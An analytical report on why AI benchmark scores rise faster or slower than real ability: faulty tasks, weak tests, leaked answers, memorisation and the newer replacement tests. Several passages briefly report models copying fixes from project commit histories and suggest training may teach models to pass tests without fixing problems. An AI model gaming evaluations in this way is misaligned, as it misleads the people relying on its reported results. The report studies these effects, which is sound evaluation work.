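The differences between developers are also small. Fable 5.1's three-point lead in software engineering equals two to three months of progress at the leading models' recent pace of 15 points a year. The best models gained about 25 points while scores on SWE-bench Verified climbed to 90%, so these differences explain only a small part of the climb.

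This comparison cannot detect the effect of training that all the leading developers do. If they all train on very many checkable software and mathematics tasks, every model improves on both kinds of test, and the result looks like general progress. It would be better to compare against work that programs can't grade. In November 2026, METR found that models did worse on tasks requiring judgment. This fits the idea that automatic checking speeds up progress, although those tasks may also be harder for other reasons.

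## How faulty tasks and leaked answers distort the pace

Scores can rise at a misleading speed even when models improve steadily. Even a perfect solver fails faulty tasks, so a benchmark that contains them looks further from being solved than it is. Contamination, the leaking of answers into models' training data, makes a benchmark look solved too soon because models can pass tasks they couldn't have worked out.

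A little algebra shows how large each effect can be. Let q be a model's success rate on the sound tasks, f the share of tasks that are faulty, and m the model's success rate on those. Its score is then

s = (1 − f)q + fm

If nobody can pass the faulty tasks, m is 0 and the ceiling is 1 − f. If 5% of the tasks are faulty, a model must solve 94.7% of the sound ones to score 90%. At 0.17 log-odds a month, the recent rate on SWE-bench Verified and OSWorld-Verified, that takes about four months longer than reaching 90% on a test without faults. If 10% are faulty, a model must solve every sound task to score 90%.

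Suppose leaked answers let a model pass a share ℓ of the tasks it would otherwise fail. On a test without faults, its score is q + ℓ(1 − q), where q is its true success rate. If ℓ is 20%, the model reaches 90% when its true success rate is 87.5%, only about six weeks early. The same leak would raise a true 10% to 28%, so leaks matter most when scores are low, unlike faults, which matter most near the top.

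### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI looked for faults in 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers independently reviewed each task, and another team checked any problem they reported. The reviewers found that 59.4% of these tasks had flaws that made them extremely difficult or impossible, even for the best model or engineer.

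The most common flaw, found in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a narrow test, which requires details that the issue doesn't mention. One such task comes from pylint, a program that checks Python code. The task is to add type hints, which show what kind of value a variable holds, to pylint's diagrams. The hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the issue, so a working solution fails if it gives the function another name.

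Another 18.8% had wide tests, which check for behavior the issue doesn't mention. In one SymPy task, the issue describes a function for finding roots in modular arithmetic that misses the root zero. The original human fix also resolved two other issues with the same function, and the tests cover all three. OpenAI's models often fixed the described problem but failed the tests for the other two. The remaining 5.1% had miscellaneous flaws.

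In all, about 82 of the 500 tasks were flawed, or 16.4%. If no model could pass them, the ceiling would be 83.6%. The record at the time was 80.9%, fewer than 15 tasks below that, so the audit seemed to explain the plateau well. The audit also suggested a far higher error rate than the 5% to 10% Epoch AI had estimated.

Six weeks later Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, and by September Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.0% on Vals AI's leaderboard. Claude Opus 5 failed 15 tasks, so it passed at least 67 of the 82 flawed ones.

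The flawed tasks also account for much of the second rise in scores. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that its reviewers considered almost impossible. If those were all the flawed tasks that GPT-5.2 solved, its overall score of 80.0% means it solved 88% of the sound tasks and 38% of the flawed ones. Claude Opus 5 solved 85 more tasks in total. On the same assumption, between 36 and 51 of these were flawed, so roughly half of the gain between the two models came from tasks that OpenAI thought no solver could fairly be expected to pass.

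### How models passed the apparent ceiling

Some of the flawed tasks were probably still solvable. OpenAI chose tasks that o3 did not consistently solve, which can include tasks it solved occasionally. A model may also be able to guess a hidden requirement. The pylint tests import `get_annotation` alongside `get_visibility`, a function from the same file, so a model that follows the project's naming conventions has a fair chance of choosing the right name. In the SymPy task, a model that checks the whole function carefully might fix all three problems without knowing that anyone had reported the other two.

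A second audit found fewer serious faults. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent inspect the tasks of 168 benchmarks. The agent labelled a flaw major if most experienced developers could not work out from the instructions what the tests would accept, and minor if they could with some effort. On SWE-bench Verified, it found major flaws in 21 tasks, including the pylint and SymPy ones, and only minor flaws in another 36.

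If the 21 tasks were impossible, the highest possible score would be 95.8%, but Claude Opus 5 scored higher. The agent flagged more tasks when it also read records of past attempts. Excluding the flagged tasks raised average scores on SWE-bench Verified by 9.9%, so the faults lowered scores but didn't set a firm limit.

Leaked answers can cancel out faults in a task, because a model that has memorized the original fix can pass an unfair test. One Django task requires a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't clearly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote that such a parameter might have arrived around Django 4.1, which was correct. The model had apparently memorized the project's release notes, which revealed what the hidden tests would check.

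Faults can also push scores up when the tests are too weak to catch wrong solutions. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a study of three systems in which 7.8% of the patches that passed SWE-bench Verified's tests were incorrect. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote extra tests for half of the tasks, aimed at untested code and plausible wrong fixes. The new tests rejected about a fifth of the passing patches from the top 30 agents, and the leader's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. That drop equals almost five months of progress, although some of the new tests may be too strict.

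Weak tests make every score too high, but they don't necessarily make scores rise faster. They would do that only if newer models passed with wrong fixes more often than older ones, which might happen if training on similar tests taught them to pass tests without fixing the problem.

### What models remember of SWE-bench

OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each task to find out how far the benchmark had leaked. GPT-5 had the task's description, tests and gold patch (the original human fix), and 15 turns to draw out details of the task from the other model. A judge model rated how much new detail each reply contained. For the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much.

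All three models could reproduce the gold patch or exact details of the issue for some tasks. Given a short hint about a Django login function, GPT-5.2 described the fix precisely, including an extra condition on the password that the hint didn't mention. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task number, reproduced the text pattern that the fix changed. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the astronomy library Astropy word for word.

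The Astropy quotation is the most convincing of these because even a competent programmer couldn't guess the exact wording of a comment, though they could work out a one-line fix. OpenAI didn't publish how often each model had memorized an answer, so its examples prove that leaks exist but don't show how much they raised scores.

*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models remembered benchmark tasks. Human experts revealed each issue to a model piece by piece, without showing it any code, and noted when its replies contained details it hadn't yet seen. Every model tested showed clear signs of memory on more than 65% of the tasks and recalled parts of the actual fix or its tests on more than 18%.

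They then disguised the projects to measure how much this familiarity helped. They reworded the issues, renamed files and functions, reordered the code, and rewrote the code around each bug without changing its behavior. Django's `QuerySet`, for instance, might become `LedgerSuite`. The last column of the table converts the resulting loss in performance into months of progress, at 0.17 log-odds a month.

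| Model | Original projects | Disguised projects | Equivalent progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 1.7 months |
| GPT 5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 2.1 months |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 2.7 months |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% | 3.4 months |

The Gemini model attempted only the 300 tasks with the strongest evidence of leakage, so its score probably fell more than it would have on the full set. Renaming caused most of the drop in the models' scores, while rewording the issue had almost no effect. Most of the models' extra effort went into navigating the code. On one Django task, an agent took 217 actions instead of 37 to reach the same fix.

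Strange names might make any project harder to understand, even one the model has never seen. To test this, Chen, Yang and colleagues disguised 110 tasks newer than GPT-5.4-mini, and the model scored 17.3% with and without the disguise. This supports their explanation, but not strongly. If the disguise had lowered the score by the same proportion as on SWE-bench Verified, the model would have solved only four or five fewer tasks, a difference that chance could easily hide.

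Some of this advantage is arguably fair. Knowing Django well makes human engineers faster too, and millions of people use it. But remembering a particular fix won't help with the next bug. The disguise removes both kinds of knowledge, so two to three months is probably an upper estimate of the lead these models got from remembered answers alone. All the scores are well below those developers report for their best models, which may depend on memory more or less than these models do.

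### Whether leaks explain the second rise

Leaks could explain the jump to 93.9% only if newer models had memorized much more than older ones. Anthropic tested this for Claude Mythos Preview by having a Claude model compare each generated patch with the gold patch and estimate the probability that the generated patch came from memory. Signs of memorization included identical code where other approaches would have worked, and comments with the same distinctive wording. A separate rule flagged long matching comments.

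Anthropic then excluded every task on which any attempt by any of its tested models looked suspicious. At its main setting, this filter removed 8% to 15% of the tasks in each of three SWE-bench variants, and Mythos's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 points. The lead on SWE-bench Verified had been 13.1 points, so at least 9.6 remained. Mythos also stayed clearly ahead at stricter and looser settings.

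The scores showed some sign of memorisation. As Anthropic put suspicious tasks back in, the older models' scores fell but Mythos's stayed about the same, as would happen if Mythos had memorised some of the harder ones. By this measure, memorisation accounts for at most about a quarter of the jump.

However, the method detects patches that resemble the gold patch, so it could miss a model that has memorized only that the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` and writes the rest itself. That is the kind of memorization that would help most on the unfair tasks. Anthropic's stronger evidence is that Mythos improved by similar or larger amounts on other coding tests, including internal ones that had never been in any training data.

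Wu, He and colleagues (2026), in *BenchChecker*, used projects' histories to identify leaked tasks. Training sets usually include recent copies of popular projects, and a recent copy contains every old fix that nobody has removed. They first tested whether a model had seen a project by asking it to complete distinctive lines of code. If it had, they checked whether each task's fix was still in the project at the model's training cutoff. On three open models with known training data, this method separated leaked tasks from clean ones well.

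On SWE-bench Verified tasks of one to four hours, excluding the leaked tasks lowered the top ten systems' scores by more than 20% of their original value. But the effect of leaks fell from 40% for 2023 models to 5% for 2025 models. If that is right, leaks inflated the early models' scores more than the later ones', and scores on clean tasks rose faster than the published scores.

These figures are rough. SWE-bench Verified has only 42 tasks in that time band, and the early models solved very few of them, so a 40% loss could be a handful of tasks. The clean tasks may also differ from the rest, because somebody later rewrote or removed the fix for many of them. Still, neither this study nor Anthropic's suggests that leaks produced most of the second rise. More of it probably came from models getting better at guessing hidden requirements, and from tasks whose flaws never made them unsolvable.

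### The FrontierMath corrections

FrontierMath's problems were unpublished, so its main weakness was faulty problems rather than leaked answers. Before the November 2024 launch, Besiroglu and colleagues had a random sample of problems reviewed a second time and found errors in only about one in 20. Value the Markets' *Epoch AI Revises FrontierMath Benchmark After Identifying Errors* gives a later estimate of 7% to 10%.

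Both estimates were far too low. After OpenAI reported errors in some of the problems, Epoch AI used AI models to screen the set. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that the screening had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that it believed most of the flags were correct. Human reviewers then checked the flags. In the version released on 12 June, Epoch AI corrected or removed 147 of the 350 problems: 128 in Tiers 1–3 (43%) and 19 in Tier 4 (38%).

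Errors in a benchmark's answer key are hard to spot when the best model solves 2% of the problems, because a problem with a wrong key looks like one more that the model failed. Once several strong models agree on an answer that differs from the key, people have a reason to check the key. The models' progress probably helped expose errors that had made their scores too low.

GPT-5.5 scored 35% (17 of 48 problems) on the first version of Tier 4 and 73% (30 of 41) on the corrected second version. Both scores are from the same model, so better mathematical ability can't explain the rise.

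If GPT-5.5 had failed all seven of the removed problems, dropping them would lift its score from 35% to 41%. If it also solved all 12 corrected problems, it would have 29 of 41, or 71%. A less generous estimate assumes that it solved the corrected problems at the same rate as the 29 sound ones. If all 17 of its original successes were among the sound problems, that rate is 59%, which would also be its score on all 41. The faults alone could therefore explain about 23 to 35 of the 38 points. The rest may come from differences between runs, since even the same model tends to solve different Tier 4 problems from one run to the next.

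The same reasoning changes the history of Tiers 1–3. The next table shows the share of sound problems each model had solved, first if fatal errors affected a third of the problems, as the screening suggested, and then if all 128 faulty problems were impossible. Both calculations assume that all the faulty problems were in the private set of 290.

| Date and model | Published score | If a third were impossible | If all 128 were impossible |
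|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025, GPT-5 | 29% | 44% | 52% |
| March 2026, GPT-5.4 Pro | 50% | 75% | 90% |

The best published score on FrontierMath took 16 months to reach 50%. If all the faulty problems were impossible, models had solved half of the sound ones by month 11. If a third of the set was impossible, they had solved half of the sound ones by month 14, around the end of 2025, when the best published score was about 41%. The faults therefore made FrontierMath appear to take two to five months longer to reach 50%. They also lowered its log-odds rate from between 0.29 and 0.34 a month to the published 0.24.

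At least three of the 128 faulty private problems must have been solvable, because only 162 private problems were sound and models had collectively solved 165 by October 2025. Assuming that all 128 were impossible is therefore slightly too extreme. Some errors may have been harmless, and in other cases a model may have made the same mistake as the problem's author.

On this evidence, much of the improvement that appeared on FrontierMath in mid-2026 had happened earlier, but faulty problems had kept scores down. GPT-5.4 Pro may already have been solving at least three-quarters of the sound problems in Tiers 1–3 when its published score was 50%.

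### The OSWorld repairs

OSWorld's faults were easier to find because anyone could run its tasks. XLANG Lab had spent more than 400 hours checking the tasks before the 2024 release, but over the next 15 months it collected about 300 reports of problems. Many came from companies testing their own models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, ByteDance and Moonshot AI. A team of about ten people spent roughly two months on the repairs.

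Many of the faults were tests that accepted only one of several valid answers. One task is to join two data files, but the instructions don't specify what to do with the second file's header row. Another is to double-space two paragraphs, but it's unclear whether this includes the empty line between them. Some tasks that XLANG Lab listed as impossible turned out to be possible. For example, a model could change the background in VS Code by installing an extension that the task's writers hadn't considered.

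Other tasks broke after the release. Shopping sites began to block automated visitors, a speed-testing site removed the export button that one task needed, and the dates in booking tasks passed. These faults accumulate, so the highest achievable score can fall while the models improve. A test that depends on live websites may therefore show a slowdown unrelated to the models.

XLANG Lab mostly changed the checking scripts rather than the instructions, to keep scores as comparable as possible. It also found that many testers had repaired their own copies instead of reporting the errors, and that some had changed tasks to get higher scores. Published results from before July 2025 may therefore come from slightly different versions of the test.

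Even after the repairs, Wang and colleagues found major flaws in 60 of the 369 tasks and minor ones in another 75. If those 60 were impossible, the highest possible score would be 83.7%, almost exactly the figure that OpenAI's audit implied for SWE-bench Verified. Again the best systems exceeded that limit, with the leading general models scoring 86% and a composite agent 90.2%.

Part of the reason may be that the AI auditor was too severe. When people checked a sample of its major findings across 12 benchmarks, they confirmed 73% fully and 91% at least in part. Some OSWorld faults also make a task easier, such as the script that accepts any lower zoom level. For both tests, subtracting the flawed tasks from 100% gave a ceiling that was too low. An audit can help identify which failures to recheck, but it can't be used to predict where scores will stop unless somebody demonstrates that the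 flawed tasks can't be passed.

### OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

Keeping a test private doesn't protect it from those who have access to it. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned the original 300 problems and owns them. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose this and received it only shortly before OpenAI announced o3's score in December 2024. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known that OpenAI was paying for them, and Epoch AI acknowledged that it should have been more open with them.

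OpenAI has all 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3 and the solutions to 237 of them. It also has 28 of the 48 original private problems in Tier 4, with solutions. Epoch AI keeps the rest as a held-out set, which makes a direct test possible. If OpenAI's models had learned the answers, they should do better on the problems whose solutions OpenAI has. Epoch AI compared GPT-5.4 Pro's results on the two groups in March 2026, before the corrections:

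| Part | OpenAI has the solutions | OpenAI doesn't have the solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |
| Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |

On Tier 4, the model solved 11 of the 20 problems that OpenAI had never seen but only 7 of the other 28, the opposite of what a leak would produce. Epoch AI reports that neither difference is statistically significant. The Tier 4 difference comes close, as Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small groups, gives a 7% probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least this unlikely. The held-out problems may have been easier, or fewer of them may have had wrong answer keys.

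On Tiers 1–3, the ten-point difference is in the direction a leak would produce. With only 53 held-out problems, the 95% range for the true difference runs from about 4 points higher on the held-out problems to 25 points lower, so the comparison can't rule out a fairly large advantage from leaked answers. It also can't detect any benefit from having seen the questions, because OpenAI has the questions for both groups in these tiers.

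Large-scale memorisation is much less likely. A model that had learned all 237 solutions would have matched the wrong answer keys as well as the right ones and scored at least 82% on Tiers 1–3, but GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50%. Claude Fable 5, whose developer has no access to the problems, later solved 36 of the 41 corrected Tier 4 problems, four fewer than GPT-6 Astra. Access may have helped OpenAI a little, but other developers saturated most of the test without it.

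### Whether privacy bought time

SWE-bench Verified's tasks and fixes were public from the start, and its best score took 20 months to reach 90%. FrontierMath's problems and answers were private, and the best score on Tiers 1–3 took at most 22 months to reach 90%, starting much lower and rising faster in log-odds. The comparison of 60 benchmarks also found no meaningful difference between public and private ones, though only four were private. SWE-bench and FrontierMath differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of privacy, but there is no sign that it slowed progress much.

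The disguised projects suggest why. If familiarity with the code was worth two to three months on SWE-bench Verified, keeping the tasks secret could have delayed saturation by about that long. The delay would be short relative to a 20-month lifetime because models that improve this quickly soon solve the tasks without that familiarity.

Keeping problems private also made errors harder to find. OSWorld's users could report its errors, and outsiders could examine any SWE-bench task and publish what they found. Few people outside Epoch AI and OpenAI could check FrontierMath's private problems, and most of the errors stayed in place for 19 months. Those undiscovered errors may partly explain why FrontierMath seemed to last longer than older mathematics tests. Privacy did make its high scores easier to trust, since a developer without access couldn't have trained on the answers. That kind of training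 can't be ruled out for SWE-bench Verified or most other tests built from public code, including SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI first recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then stopped when OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* put its share of broken tasks at about 30%.

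## How fast the replacement tests are being solved

Developers began moving to harder tests well before scores on the old ones reached the maximum. The replacements have longer tasks, different grading or problems that nobody had solved, so the first results help show which of these features slow models' progress.

| Test | Released | Main change | First best score | Latest best score | Months between |
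|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | September 2025 | Longer code changes, four languages | 23.3% | 93.0% | 14 |
| MirrorCode | 2026 | Rebuilding whole programs | Early tasks solved before release | Largest programs unfinished | – |
| OSWorld 2.0 | June 2026 | Desktop jobs of about 1.6 hours | 20.6% | 72.6%, with partial credit | Not comparable |
| FrontierMath Erdős | September 2026 | Unsolved problems, computer-checked proofs | 3% | 3%, though people and AI systems have solved 25% | 2 |
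| FrontierCode 2.0 | October 2026 | Grading by whether a maintainer would merge the change | 49.1% | 49.1% | – |

Only SWE-bench Pro has been in use long enough to compare its lifetime with those of the older tests.

### SWE-bench Pro

SWE-bench Pro keeps the format of its predecessor but requires longer code changes. Its public set has 731 tasks in Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript, according to CAIS. Scale AI, which built the test, also has a set of tasks from private commercial code.

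Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* reports that GPT-5 scored 23.3% and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 23.1% when the benchmark launched. Both had scored about 75% on SWE-bench Verified the month before. On private code from commercial projects, GPT-5 scored 14.9% and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 17.8%. These scores may be lower because the models can't have memorised that code, but the commercial projects may also contain harder tasks.

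These models could do better than their launch scores. When Scale AI later ran models with no cost limit and up to 250 turns, GPT-5 at high reasoning effort scored 36.3% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 43.7%. GPT-5's gain equals almost four months of progress at the rate on SWE-bench Verified.

The leading scores then rose quickly. Morph's *SWE-bench Pro* (2026) lists Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, at 77.8%. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* gives 69.2% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 80.3% for Claude Fable 5, released in June. Claude Opus 5.5 later reached 89.9%, and Claude Fable 5.2 reached 93.0% in November, according to LLM Reference's *SWE-bench Pro*.

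That is a rise of 0.27 log-odds a month over 14 months, or 0.22 if we start from GPT-5's 36.3%. SWE-bench Verified started higher, at 33%, but its best score took 20 months to pass 90%. Making the tasks longer and adding languages lowered the first scores but did not delay saturation.

The shared format may be one reason. When SWE-bench Verified came out in August 2024, researchers had few repair tasks with working tests to train on. They had tens of thousands by September 2025, when SWE-bench Pro came out, so the models tested on it had already been trained on this kind of work. This fits the idea that automatic checking speeds up progress, although general improvement in the models would also have raised scores.

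All these recent scores come from the developers' own runs. Scale AI runs every model in the same scaffold, and the best score Morph lists from its leaderboard is 61.5%, for Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, followed by 59.1% for GPT-5.4. The newest Claude models are not at the top, probably because Scale AI has not run them. They could instead do much worse in its scaffold, but Claude Opus 5 did slightly better in Vals AI's minimal scaffold than in Anthropic's own run of SWE-bench Verified.

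The developers' scores don't yet meet the full definition of saturation. The top five on LLM Reference's list range from 80.3% to 93.0%, which gives a saturation index of 0.14. SWE-bench Verified's index was also 0.14 in April 2026 and was 0.92 five months later.

### Scores above the audits' ceilings

SWE-bench Pro also has its predecessor's faults. In May 2026 Datacurve, which makes a rival test, drew 30 tasks at random and had ten model configurations attempt each one three times. A language model judged whether each attempt solved the problem. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* (2026), SWE-bench Pro's tests accepted 8.5% of the wrong solutions and rejected 24% of the correct ones.

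If q is the share of tasks that a model truly solves, its expected score at those error rates is

s = 0.76q + 0.085(1 − q)

A perfect solver would score 76%. Claude Fable 5 passed that in June, and Claude Fable 5.2 is 17 points above it.

Two other audits also gave ceilings that were too low. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong post, checked the whole set and judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. OpenAI's audit put the share of broken tasks at about 30%. In that audit, five engineers reviewed each of 286 tasks that an automated filter had flagged, and this review classed 249 as broken.

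Some of those 249 tasks are broken in ways that help models. For about 69 of them, or 9.4% of the benchmark, the engineers' most common complaint was that weak tests let incomplete fixes pass. The other 180 or so should be unfairly hard. If Anthropic used the public set, Claude Fable 5.2 failed about 51 tasks in total, so it passed at least 129 of those 180.

Models may have guessed the hidden requirements, as they seem to have done on SWE-bench Verified. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* also reports that Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, which record past changes. Guessing and copying can both raise scores without any improvement in programming ability, so part of the rapid rise may not be real progress.

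Datacurve's own test, DeepSWE, was meant to avoid these problems. According to Epoch AI, it has 113 tasks that programmers wrote from scratch and never added to the public projects, with hand-written checks of what the software does. The code changes are about five times as long as those in SWE-bench Pro. In Datacurve's comparison, DeepSWE's checks accepted 0.3% of wrong solutions and rejected 1.1% of correct ones.

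The best models soon had similar scores on DeepSWE, despite its better checks. In September 2026, four months after Datacurve published its comparison, OpenAI listed four models between 72.7% and 74.1% and a fifth at 69.9%. The saturation index for these five is 0.95. If DeepSWE's checks are as accurate as Datacurve found, the highest achievable score is close to 100% and the test has stagnated rather than saturated, so a better model could still outscore the others.

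### Whether a maintainer would merge the change

Even accurate tests measure only whether the code works. METR found that maintainers would reject about half of the fixes that pass the tests on SWE-bench Verified, which suggests that programmers hold each other to a much stricter standard. The coding company Cognition built FrontierCode to measure that stricter standard by grading whether a project's maintainer would merge a change.

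FrontierCode scores are hard to compare over time because the benchmark has more than one version. In June, The Decoder reported 29.3% for Claude Fable 5 and 13.4% for Claude Opus 4.8. In September, OpenAI's comparison listed Claude Fable 5 at 53.5% on the main part of FrontierCode 1.1. That 24.2-point difference, for the same model, is about as large as six months of progress on SWE-bench Verified.

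Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra scored within 0.2 points of each other on version 1.1. OpenAI had instructed Astra to follow the project's conventions and avoid unnecessary test files. Those instructions could make a change easier to merge without making the model better at finding the fix.

Cognition released FrontierCode 2.0 on 27 October. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026), published 13 days later, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on it, the best result in its comparison. The same model scored 93.0% on SWE-bench Pro. We would expect this gap if models had learned mainly to pass tests, but the two benchmarks use different tasks, and harder tasks alone could also produce it.

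### MirrorCode and very long tasks

MirrorCode, which Epoch AI and METR developed, lengthens software tasks the most. A model must rebuild an existing command-line program without seeing its source code. It gets the documentation and a working copy of the program, which it can run on any input. The programs range from small file utilities to Pkl, a programming language from Apple with roughly 100,000 lines of code.

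Tom Adamczewski, who led the work, expected the test to be very hard, but he said on Epoch AI's podcast that models had saturated many of the early tasks before the benchmark was ready. The hardest task they had definitely completed was rebuilding a converter for Markdown, a simple text format. The original converter has about 16,000 lines of C. Adamczewski guessed that an experienced engineer without AI would need several weeks to rebuild it, though nobody had timed one.

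The best models could not finish the largest programs, even with up to about a billion tokens. Adamczewski's best guess was that a larger token budget would let them finish programs of about 100,000 lines. Much larger software exists, so the designers can keep adding harder tasks, but each one costs more to build and run.

These results are hard to explain by task length alone. A model that solved every early MirrorCode task could do weeks of human work, while the best models completed only about a fifth of OSWorld 2.0's tasks, which take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours. MirrorCode specifies exactly what a model must produce and places no limit on how often it can check its output against the original program, so the model can find and correct its mistakes over a very long run. Adamczewski gives the same explanation, and it fits the earlier calculation in which fixing 90% of mistakes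 helped as much as making 90% fewer.

Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's benchmarking team, said on the podcast that even a test saturated on release is useful because it replaces a vague impression of progress with a number. Such a test is useful to a buyer choosing a model today, but less useful to someone who wants to follow progress over the next two years.

### Two ways of scoring OSWorld 2.0

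OSWorld 2.0 has 108 long tasks on desktops and in web applications. According to Epoch AI, each task has an average of about 27 weighted checkpoints, and the official leaderboard reports both the share of tasks an agent completes by passing every checkpoint and a partial score, which is the average share of checkpoints it passes on each task.

The best score at launch, 20.6%, appears to count only fully completed tasks. OpenAI labels GPT-6 Astra's 72.6% as a partial score, and that run used only the tasks that work without internet access. The change in scoring could account for most or all of the apparent rise between the two figures, which is about 0.8 log-odds a month, more than four times the rate on the original OSWorld.

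A partial score is a poor guide to how many tasks an agent finishes. If an agent had an independent 72.6% chance of passing each of a task's 27 equally weighted checkpoints, it would complete about one task in 5,700. If it passed either all or none of the checkpoints on each task, it would complete 72.6% of them. The real figure must lie in between, because checkpoints within a task are related and an early mistake can cause several later failures.

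Partial credit also makes long tasks much easier to score on. An agent that misses one checkpoint out of 27 loses about four points on that task, instead of all credit for it. An agent with independent errors would have to pass 97.5% of the checkpoints to complete half of the tasks in full.

The partial scores can be compared with each other. OpenAI gives 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 70.2% for Claude Opus 5, both July models, and 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra in September. Astra also took less simulated time per task, about 40 minutes compared with 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Two months of modest gains are too little to estimate how long the benchmark will last, and partial scores don't show how fast full completion is rising.

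OpenAI excluded Anthropic's results for Claude Fable 5.1 from its comparison, noting that Anthropic's system card used modified tasks and grading.

### Mathematics without known answers

Epoch AI's next mathematics tests use problems that nobody had solved. The first, FrontierMath: Open Problems, has about 50 problems from working mathematicians. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* divides them into four tiers of importance, from "Moderately Interesting" to "Breakthrough".

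A problem qualifies only if it is unsolved and a program can check a proposed solution. A program can do this when the answer is an object that is hard to find but easy to test, such as a graph with certain properties. This requirement rules out most open problems, which ask for a proof of a general statement.

A program can also confirm that an object has the right properties, but it can't confirm that no such object exists. Epoch AI estimates that between 10% and 40% of the problems have no solution that a model could submit. Solving one of the problems would mean disproving the smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions, which may well be true. A perfect solver might therefore solve only 60% to 90% of the set.

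Epoch AI doesn't report a percentage for each model, and it removes a problem once somebody has solved it. The test therefore has no launch score or rate of improvement to compare with the others. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* describes the solution of one problem, a conjecture that Will Brian and Paul Larson published in 2019 and had since tried several times to settle without success. The problem was in the test's lowest tier, but Brian planned to publish the solution.

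### FrontierMath Erdős

FrontierMath Erdős avoids one-way checking by asking for a complete proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website of problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, chose 68 conjectures from the 652 problems still open there in August 2026. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) set no upper limit on difficulty and required that a human solution to each conjecture be worthy of a high-level journal.

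Each model gets one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. The model has mathematical software and an offline collection of 476,000 papers, but no internet access. In the first run, GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures, and four other models solved none.

Spending more helped only a little. Epoch AI made further attempts with larger budgets and different agent setups, which brought Astra's total to five. Every successful attempt on three of the five problems cost more than $300. The full effort cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the benchmark run, and 172 attempts on the remaining problems solved none of them.

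The success rates suggest that a higher limit would have raised the score only slightly. Astra solved its two benchmark problems in every recorded attempt, six attempts at one and four at the other. It solved another problem in two attempts out of four, and each of the last two in one attempt out of three. With a budget large enough for all these solutions, a single run would solve about three problems on average, or 5%. This is a rough estimate because the larger attempts were not systematic.

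Solutions then came quickly from elsewhere. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) counted 17 of the 68 conjectures as solved by 29 October, less than two months after launch. The count includes solutions by people and AI systems under any conditions. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's October release of more than 700 proofs.

Seventeen solutions are 25% of the set, but this is not a model's score. OpenAI's systems may have had far more than $300 per problem, and the total combines successes from different attempts. It shows that AI could solve more of the set in October than the launch score suggested, but not how many of the new solutions a single model could find under Epoch AI's limits.

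Scores on the original FrontierMath Tier 4, before Epoch AI corrected its problems, rose by 0.27 log-odds a month. If Astra's 3% rose at that rate, the best score would reach 50% after about 13 months and 90% after 21. Including scores on the corrected version raises the rate to 0.46, at which the best score would reach 90% after about 12 months. The last part of the rise should take longer, because Epoch AI built Tier 4 from problems that their authors could solve, whereas Bloom's list also includes famous problems that have resisted decades of work. According to the S-shaped model used earlier, a wider range of difficulty should make scores rise more slowly.

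Writing proofs in Lean adds another difficulty. After an OpenAI model settled Erdős's unit distance conjecture with an 18-page proof, a separate effort to formalise it took 1.2 million lines of Lean, mainly because Lean's standard library lacked an important earlier result. A model could find a correct argument but run out of money while formalising it. If so, scores might rise suddenly once the library improves, even if models get no better at mathematics.

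The set may also become less useful without saturating, because later models may be trained on published solutions. Epoch AI can remove the problems with published solutions when it tests newer models, but for a model trained on everything published by the end of October, at most 51 problems would remain.

### First Proof

A group of mathematicians organises First Proof, which uses new problems each time and has experts read the proofs. Contributors supply questions from their own research that they have solved but never published. The results of the February 2026 pilot were mixed, and the AI companies' private efforts did far better than their public models.

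For the second round, in June, the organisers ran four systems themselves on ten problems. Adamczewski and Bloom report that 30 referees assessed 39 submissions, two or three to each, and that seven of the problems received at least one passing grade. Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*, credits the best system with six or seven problems, a range that reflects proofs on the borderline between minor and serious flaws.

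That system, from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, was built on ChatGPT-5.5 Pro, which could consult other models when it got stuck. ChatGPT-5.5 Pro alone solved four or five of the ten problems. With so few problems, a difference of about two could be luck, but it is consistent with the gains from better scaffolds on other tests.

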